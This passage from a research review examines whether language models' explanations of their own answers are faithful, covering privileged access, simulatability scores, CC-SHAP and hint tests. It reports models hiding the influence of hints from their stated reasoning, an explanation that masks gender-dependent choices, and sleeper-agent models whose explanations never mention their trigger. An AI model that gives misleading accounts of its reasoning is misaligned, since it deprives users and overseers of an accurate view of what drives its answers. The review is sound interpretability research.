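The first test added random noise to the vectors representing the input words. If the explanations stayed sensible while the labels changed, or the reverse, the model was probably producing the two by different means. On the older release of CoS-E, labels and explanations both remained stable at low noise and broke down at about the same point. At a noise variance of 10, the model still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it produced neither a usable label nor a sensible explanation, only fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets gave similar results.

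This is fairly weak evidence of a shared process. At high noise, the model can no longer write normal text, and that alone may make the label and explanation fail together. Accuracy fell to zero rather than to chance because Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to write the word that separates it from the explanation. A separate explainer given the same noisy input might also break down at about the same noise level, but they didn't include one.

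The second test checked whether the same input words mattered for the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each word affected each of the two. They then hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words, trained a new model on the altered data and compared the results with those from hiding random words. On all three datasets, hiding the words that mattered for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered for the label also made the explanations worse than hiding random words did.

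A joint model could fail this test, so passing it is informative. But some words are useful for almost any task with a sentence pair. In the land rover example, hiding "land rover" and "vehicle" would make it harder both to choose the label and to write the explanation, even for two unrelated models. Retraining adds to the problem, because the new model's performance depends on whether the remaining words contain enough information to learn the task, which may not show whether the original model used the hidden words for a particular answer.

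### Giving a joint model evidence about important words

The models above learned to explain by imitating people who knew nothing about the model. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, tried to supply the missing information. Their system, G-TEx, gives a self-rationalising model evidence about which input words mattered to a prediction. Sun includes an expanded account in a 2026 thesis. The system works in four steps:

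1. A base model learns to predict labels without explanations.
2. For each input, the researchers use the base model's attention weights, which control how much information passes between words, to select important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases.
3. They turn the selection into a graph that connects the important words.
4. A small extra layer in a self-rationalising model uses the graph to pass information between the connected words. This model then learns to write both the label and the explanation.

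For the land rover pair, the graph might connect "land rover" with "vehicle", which should make the explanation more likely to mention them.

The evidence comes from the base model, but the explanation accompanies an answer from the self-rationalising model, which may rely on different words. If the base model relied on "river" and the self-rationalising model on "vehicle", the graph would steer the explanation towards the wrong word. G-TEx also has to run both models, which removes much of the usual efficiency gain from a joint design.

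To test faithfulness, Yuan and colleagues inserted random adjectives before nouns, making 16 altered versions of each input. An input counted as a failure if, in at least one version, the adjective changed the predicted label but the new explanation didn't mention it. They tested T5-large and BART-large on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, where the model has to pick the statement that goes against common sense. The table, in which lower numbers are better, compares an ordinary self-rationalising model with G-TEx, using phrase pairs for e-SNLI and single words for ComVE.

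| Model and dataset | Failures among inputs whose label changed: ordinary | G-TEx | Failures among all inputs: ordinary | G-TEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 47.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| BART, e-SNLI | 57.7% | 45.2% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| T5, ComVE | 92.4% | 90.5% | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| BART, ComVE | 91.1% | 87.9% | 70.5% | 58.3% |

The improvement on e-SNLI is substantial on both measures. On ComVE, G-TEx reduced failures among all inputs by about 12 points, mostly because fewer labels changed. For T5, the share of inputs whose label changed fell from about 75% to 63%, calculated by dividing the overall failure rate by the failure rate among changed labels. When a label changed, the explanation still failed to account for it about nine times in ten.

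The choice of evidence also affects the failure rate. With word pairs or phrase pairs instead of single words, G-TEx raised T5's overall failure rate on ComVE from 69.0% to about 77% and 76%, respectively. On ECQA, word pairs lowered T5's rate from 24.8% to 21.7%, while every method based on BART had a reported failure rate of 100%. Sun concludes that the benefits can depend on the model and task.

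An explanation may pass this test and still be unfaithful. Suppose that inserting "blue" before "land rover" changes the label from neutral to entailment, and the new explanation is "A blue land rover is a vehicle". It passes because it contains "blue", although it doesn't indicate that the colour changed the answer. G-TEx encourages the model to mention selected input words, so the model's score could improve partly because its explanations repeat more of the input. Sun also cites critics who argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the explanation reflects its internal computation.

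Yuan and colleagues compared G-TEx only with other self-rationalising models. A separate explainer could use the same highlighted words as evidence, perhaps more naturally. The base model already predicts labels without writing explanations, so it could serve as the task model, and these words would then come from the same model as the answer.

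## Can a language model explain itself better than another model can?

Large language models seem to explain themselves slightly better than other models can explain them. In the most direct experiment, from 2026, explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit of self-explanations. When researchers train explainers on measured facts about a model, a copy of that model often does better than an unrelated model, but a closely related model can match or outperform the copy.

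### What privileged access means

*Privileged access* is the special access people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a hungry person can feel but others have to infer from what the person says and does. For language models, the term means an advantage that a model has over other models in describing itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the *privileged access hypothesis* as the claim that a model can, under the right conditions, draw on internal computations that an observer can't reliably recover from its behaviour, and that this makes it a better interpreter of itself.

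A different model has only the text, but it may still find the task model's reason for its answer. Given the land rover pair and the answer "entailment", it can work out why a sensible reader would choose that label. If the task model relied on the same reason, the other model's explanation is faithful, even without access to the task model's states. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many tendencies and shortcuts.

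To establish privileged access, a self-explanation has to help more than an outsider's explanation would. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard of this kind in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, someone takes a sleeper's temperature. The sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else in the room could have read it too.

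### How much a model's own explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured the benefit of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their simulator sees a question, the task model's answer and a second, related question. It predicts how the task model will answer the second question, first without the task model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

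NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 70% to 80%. They close 10 points of the 30-point gap to perfect prediction, so NSG is 10 / 30, or about 33%. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same score. An NSG of 0 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means they reduced it. The simulator always has the original answer, so an explanation can't score well just by giving that answer away, a problem LAS tries to correct.

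The questions come from seven datasets. Three are medical and cover heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Another three cover whether employees quit, people's incomes and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh contains moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one group or another. Every question has two possible answers. For most datasets, the related question is a real record that differs from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 question pairs from each dataset. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five simulators.

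Every model's explanations improved the simulators' accuracy. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The very small models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models were not reliably better.

NSG differed greatly between subjects, at 42.8% for the diabetes questions and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so simulators predicted its choices considerably better when they ignored its explanations. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. A simulator that always predicted Gemma 3 27B's most common answer would reach an NSG of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% with its explanations.

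Part of the gain also reflects weaknesses in the simulators. Without an explanation, they predicted too often that the answer would change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the explanations cut this to 18%. The two most accurate simulators, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points of accuracy, while the other three gained 11 to 12. NSG was about 23% to 24% for the stronger pair and 33% to 36% for the rest, although the stronger pair made fewer predictions. A better simulator might gain even less from the explanations.

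### Swapping in another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help a simulator, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The simulator still predicted the original model's answer to the related question. They used the three best models from each family and excluded simulators from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation, in case sharing a family made the explanation easier to use.

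| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other families' explanations | Advantage of own explanations (points) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

In every model family, self-explanations improved simulators' predictions more than explanations from other models did, even when the other model was stronger. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Simulators predicted the GPT-5 models' answers correctly about 71% of the time without any explanation, so an advantage of 4.3 points of NSG amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in 80.

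One case from the employee data shows how the advantage can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the related question, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models disagreed. All five simulators predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

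Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their explanations can draw on that text. This can't be the whole cause of the advantage, because the Gemma models don't reason this way and still explained themselves better. In a separate exchange of explanations, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept advantages of 8.9 and 3.4 points respectively with their reasoning switched off. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead learn facts about themselves during training, which would be a simpler explanation than introspection. A model could then report that it gives a lot of weight to job tenure without examining how it reached this particular answer, and an outside model could learn the same fact.

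The swap test has a more basic limit as a comparison with post-hoc explanation, because the outside model explains *its own* answer, which is identical to the target's. When Mayne and colleagues substituted Sonnet's explanation for GPT-5.2's, the simulator received Sonnet's reasons for giving that answer. A separate explainer would receive GPT-5.2's answer and explain why GPT-5.2 gave it. It might do better than the swapped explanations, because it could use whatever it had learned about GPT-5.2, including examples of that model's past answers. But it would also have to explain answers it considers wrong, which the swap test leaves out, and it might do worse on those. The 88% to 95% in the table is therefore only a rough guide to what a separate explainer could achieve.

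The test also can't show whether any advantage of self-explanation comes from being the same model or just a similar one, because every outside explanation came from a model in another family. GPT-5 mini, for example, might explain GPT-5.2 as well as GPT-5.2 explains itself.

### When all the simulators are wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the ten models with published rates, this happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Some of these explanations may have been useless rather than misleading, since the rate includes cases in which the simulators would have been wrong without the explanation.

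In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, which contradicts that principle. Its explanations did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

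In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This offers little support for the idea that models conceal their use of sensitive characteristics. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant information.

### Training explainers on measured facts

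In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a target model and trained explainer models to state the results in words, using these measurements instead of human-written explanations. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model, and both were trained on the same kind of data.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions, choosing the letter at random, and recorded the target's answers with and without it. The explainer received the question and the hint, and had to state whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and what the target would answer without it. The table gives the share of cases in which the explainer got both parts right.

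| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

Each target's own trained copy explained it best, by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. The untrained models did very badly, so even if a model has useful access to its own workings, it may not use that access when simply asked.

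To be right, the explainer has to name the answer that the target would give without the hint. A copy of Qwen can probably do this by answering the question itself, since it has nearly the same knowledge and makes many of the same mistakes, whereas Llama has to predict Qwen's mistakes. This would be a real benefit of using the same model, but it comes from being able to repeat the task and doesn't require the model to be able to report why it chose an answer.

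In another experiment, the researchers changed the target's internal states directly. While the target processed "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its vectors with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. With Qwen as the target, the trained copy of Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama. With Llama as the target, the trained copy of Llama scored 48.6%, compared with 41.7% for Qwen.

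### Describing the inside of a model

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe *features*, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that become active for a particular kind of text. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". The explainer receives the feature as a vector inserted among its input words and writes a description.

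The next table gives results for the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first score, out of 100, measures how closely the explainer's descriptions matched existing ones. The second measures how well a description predicts where in a text a whole internal vector will be active, with 100 for perfect correlation. This second test is harder, and the explainers had not trained on whole vectors.

| Explainer | Features | Whole internal vectors |
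|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter only | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, vectors aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target's copy clearly beat Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, did just as well as the copy. When the researchers repeated the test with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 57.1, the target's own copy scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Similarity to the target therefore seems to matter more than being the target, and a similar model that is better at following instructions can outscore the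 copy.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that results like these follow from the architecture and are not evidence of introspection. A model already processes vectors in its own internal format, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them. The scores for Llama-3.1-70B fit this account, because they rose sharply when the researchers trained a translation between the two models' vectors beforehand. The objection applies less well to the hint experiment, where both explainers received ordinary text.

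Whatever its cause, the advantage reduces the amount of training data needed. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own, lower final scores. Measuring facts about a model takes a lot of computation, so a developer with a limited budget has good reason to train the explainer from a copy of the target model or a close relative.

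Training a small LoRA adapter worked as well as training all of the weights, so an explainer that runs as an adapter on the frozen task model may lose little accuracy.

These explainers fall between separate explanation and self-explanation. Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and trained a copy of it, which they acknowledge is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. After full training, the copy has different weights from the target, and it did not produce the answers it explains. By the usual definition, it is a separate explainer that started out as the task model. Barez and colleagues note that researchers who build explainers for internal states typically start from a copy of the target, and that this usually works better than starting from another model. The experiments by Li and colleagues are therefore at least as informative about how to build a separate explainer as about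 whether models can explain themselves.

### Evidence against privileged access

In an influential early experiment, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate, which suggested it had information that its behaviour alone did not reveal. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics replied that models generally predict similar models better. Every model is most similar to itself, and the critics found no further advantage in self-prediction once they accounted for this.

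A test of grammatical knowledge also gave a negative result. Researchers asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant negative result in *Would this change your answer?*. They used Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, nearly the same pair as Li and colleagues. They looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, rather than planting hints, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short program would do in 26 of 30 attempts. The program had parameters called "max" and "min", but it could return numbers larger than "max". After the researchers renamed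 the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. They trained Qwen and Llama on questions about themselves and about each other. For both targets, the outside model did as well as the model trained on itself. In the study's main training experiment, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model were each trained on questions about themselves. Both scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although Claude received only the conversation and had no special training on the target.

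Differences between the two studies could explain why only one found an advantage. In the hint experiment, the explainer had to produce the target's exact answer to an exam question, which favours a model with the same knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explainer the target's whole response and asked only whether an edit would change it. Their questions cover much more varied causes, so they are closer to what a user would want explained. If privileged access were a general ability, it should have appeared in their results too.

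Models also fail to identify their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) described a case in which Google's Gemini wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own temperature, and treated this as introspection in a minimal sense. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

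This is good evidence that a confident self-report can rest entirely on text that anyone could read. It is weaker evidence about explanations of answers, because the reasons for an answer pass through the network. The network has no internal record of the temperature setting, which software applies after the network has computed its word probabilities.

There is some evidence that models have real access to their internal states. In one experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, researchers added the internal pattern for text in capital letters while a model processed an unrelated request, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model correctly named the added idea. Barez and colleagues conclude from the evidence as a whole that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That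 seems right, so a separate explainer has a realistic chance of matching self-explanation on many tasks.

### Measured evidence put into words

A separate explainer can also use measurements of the task model to make up for its lack of access. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared explanations built from such measurements with explanations that models wrote about themselves. Their three task models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage did not answer. Hong and Roth estimated which sentences and words mattered most using MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of a passage and records how the model's answer changes.

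Hong and Roth put these estimates into words either with a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" followed by a quotation from the passage, or by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same evidence as one fluent sentence. The task models also wrote their own explanations, either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions, using only the single most important sentence or word.

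| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Template, sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Template, most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

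For all three models, a quoted sentence helped at least three times as much as the explanation the model wrote after answering. Good evidence about a model can therefore matter more than whether the explainer is that model. The model's step-by-step reasoning helped most, but reasoning written before an answer can also shape that answer, so its advantage does not come only from the model having written it.

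GPT-4o-mini's fluent sentences lost most of the benefit of the quotations, even though they drew on the same measurements. A developer who builds a separate explainer this way might do better to show users the relevant sentence than to have a language model paraphrase it. The measurements also take extra computation, because MExGen has to run the task model repeatedly on altered versions of the passage.

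The advantage of quotations depends on how researchers measure it. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each task model's answers, with and without explanations in its training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. Quotations may therefore help a capable simulator make predictions without teaching a smaller model much about how the task model behaves.

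Even the step-by-step reasoning was only partly specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to them. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. This led the simulator to predict, correctly, that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

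## Does it matter whether the same model explains before or after it answers?

An explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Neither order guarantees a faithful explanation, and studies that directly compare the two orders have conflicting results on which produces more useful explanations.

### What the order changes

When a model explains first, it computes its answer from text that includes the explanation. Suppose someone replaces its explanation for the land rover pair, "A land rover is a vehicle", with "The driver stopped before the river" before it answers. The answer may then change from "entailment" to "contradiction". An answer-first model has already written "entailment" when it starts explaining, so editing its explanation can't change that answer.

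In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if the answer depends on it, and *explanatory faithfulness* if it reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation that comes after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness. One that comes before can have both, but it can also influence the answer while leaving out something that had more influence on the answer.

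Cheah and colleagues describe the answer-first case with two equations, and the explanation-first case has a matching pair:

- answer-first: y = f(x, u₁), then e = g(x, y, u₂)
- explanation-first: e = g(x, u₂), then y = f(x, e, u₁)

Here *u₁* and *u₂* stand for hidden influences on the answer and the explanation, such as habits from training and chance in word choice. The same habit can influence both. A model that has learned to associate *sleeping* with contradictions may explain why the driver can't be asleep and then answer "contradiction". The habit produced both the explanation and the answer, even though the text reads as if one led to the other.

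The model may also have settled on its answer before it starts to explain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) summarises two relevant studies. Boppana and colleagues used probes, which extract information from a model's internal states, and found that models often commit to an answer early in their reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that the reasoning has less and less influence on the answer after about 70% to 85% of its length. The earlier reasoning can still affect the answer.

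An explanation generated after the answer has a different weakness, because the model can fit it to that answer. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 55% and "neutral" 45%, and "neutral" is sampled. The explanation will then support "neutral", although in most other runs it would have supported "entailment". *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this randomness instead of treating a single run as conclusive.

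### Does the answer depend on the explanation?

Causal faithfulness is fairly easy to test, because researchers can damage an explanation and see whether the answer changes. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran several such tests, which Lanham and colleagues had designed for chain-of-thought reasoning. One test cuts the reasoning short, and another inserts a mistake, such as 1 × 2 × 3 = 8, and lets the model continue.

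On e-SNLI, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 changed its answer in 27% of cases when its reasoning was cut short and in 18% when a mistake was inserted. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 42% and 38%, so most answers from both versions stayed the same.

The explanations may still have value despite this result. The larger model answered 44% of these questions correctly without reasoning and 41% with it, so it did about as well without the reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank object that such a test can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that reasonably goes back to the question. The same test would be more informative on a problem that the model can solve only in several written steps.

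### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank designed their measure, CC-SHAP, to work whether the model explains before or after it answers. It compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a similar test on T5, checking whether the same words were important to both the answer and the explanation, but CC-SHAP doesn't require retraining the model.

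The method has four steps:

1. Hide random selections of input words and record how the probability of the answer changes when each word returns. A weighted average of these changes gives the word's *Shapley value*, φ, which is positive if the word made the answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, so that the contribution of word *j* becomes a share: rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|).
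3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, then average the shares.
4. Compare the two lists of shares with cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the explanation "A land rover is a vehicle" draws on three parts of the land rover pair in the proportions below. The table compares these proportions with those for two possible ways of reaching "entailment".

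| | "land rover" | "vehicle" | "river" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer based on the meaning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Answer based on the repeated word *river* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The explanation is equally plausible in both cases, but CC-SHAP is much lower when the model used the shortcut.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested GPT-2 and ten models, five base and five chat, from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. They used 100 examples per task and asked each model to explain its answer both after giving it and, as chain-of-thought, before. The next table shows scores averaged over all 11 models for three tasks: e-SNLI, ComVE and a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

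| Task | Average, explanation after | Average, explanation before | Models higher with explanation after | Models higher with explanation before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.05 | 0.04 | 7 | 3 |
| Pronouns | 0.06 | −0.01 | 6 | 4 |
| ComVE | 0.03 | 0.06 | 5 | 6 |

Neither order is consistently better. Explaining first has an advantage on ComVE almost entirely because of GPT-2, which scored 0.35. Without GPT-2, both orders average 0.03.

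All of these averages are close to zero, so the inputs that mattered for the answer were largely unrelated to those that mattered for the explanation. Chat models usually scored higher than their base versions, but the highest score for any of them on these tasks was 0.25. A low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the average includes words such as "is" and "a", which may depend on different inputs from the word that states the reason. The models are also old and small by current standards.

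### Faithfulness or consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of faithfulness measure something weaker, which they call *self-consistency*. The tests change an input or an explanation and check whether the model's outputs still fit together, without examining the computation that produced them. A model could use separate internal processes for its answers and explanations and still keep them consistent, or use one process for both and contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank apply the same criticism to CC-SHAP, although they believe it comes closer to the model's workings because it tracks what each input contributed.

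Their results support the criticism. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on each of the other five chain-of-thought tests. Its answers hardly changed when the text did, so it passed the test that adds a misleading suggestion and failed the one that adds a mistake to its reasoning.

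One reply is that users need explanations that are consistent with the model's behaviour. Hong and Roth ask whether explanations that aren't strictly faithful can still help people anticipate what a model will do. A loan officer, for example, may care less about a model's internal computation than about whether it would decide differently for an applicant with a higher income. An explanation that reliably helps the officer predict this is useful, whatever process produced it. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue similarly that written reasoning can reveal dangerous behaviour to people monitoring a model, even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly.

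This reply is convincing for ordinary inputs that resemble the tested ones, but much weaker for rare or deliberately hidden behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Such a model's explanations could agree with its behaviour in every test without ever mentioning the trigger.

### Which order helps more with prediction?

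Hong and Roth compared the two orders on this practical standard. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and gave explanations in each order. Two other language models, one weaker and one stronger, served as simulators, predicting those models' answers to altered questions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The table gives the average gain in the simulators' accuracy, in percentage points.

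| Simulator | Gain, explanation before the answer | Gain, explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Stronger | 14.9 | 15.6 |

The differences are too small to favour either order. By contrast, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a separate study by Hong and Roth, used questions about Wikipedia passages and found that reasoning before the answer helped far more than an explanation after it. The different tasks may explain the different results. The passage questions had open answers, so long reasoning could reveal exactly what a model would write, whereas a short justification may be enough to predict a "yes" or "no".

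Simulators also tend to assume that a model will repeat its original answer. Explanations from GPT-4 reduced this tendency, especially when its original answer was wrong. In those cases, explanations written after the answer reduced the stronger simulator's tendency more than chain-of-thought did, across all seven kinds of altered question. Results for the weaker simulator were mixed.

Explanations helped people less than they helped language models. When 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This weakens the case for settling for useful explanations, since users may become much more confident in their predictions but only slightly more accurate. Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because the language models could decline to guess. Without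 explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than random guessing, so part of its improvement may come from guessing more often.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which measures explanations by normalised simulatability gain, randomised the order of answer and explanation. Its conclusions also held when the simulators received the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users.

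### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hint tests check whether reasoning that comes before an answer mentions something that changed the answer. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

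Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size. Some newer models therefore do much better than the first results suggested, but even the best failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten.

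How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that referred to their own earlier answers. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In his second analysis, Young took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and compared the model's reasoning with the text that users see in the final answer.

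| Where hint-related words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who read only the final answer would usually see no sign of the hint, though this varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in its reasoning in 93% of cases but in none of its 819 final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, such words appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer in only 19.6% of cases. The final answers were not necessarily meant as explanations, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations that a user asks for afterwards.

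Young's method probably overstates how often models admit in their reasoning that a hint influenced them. He searched for words such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", which can also appear when a model restates the question or discusses something else. The reasoning is often thousands of tokens long, which makes chance matches more likely. For hints from a professor, the keywords appeared in the reasoning in 97.5% of cases, but a language model that judged full transcripts in the first study found an acknowledgement in only 53.9%. The second analysis also includes cases in which a model might have made the same mistake without any hint.

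### Revising an explanation after the answer

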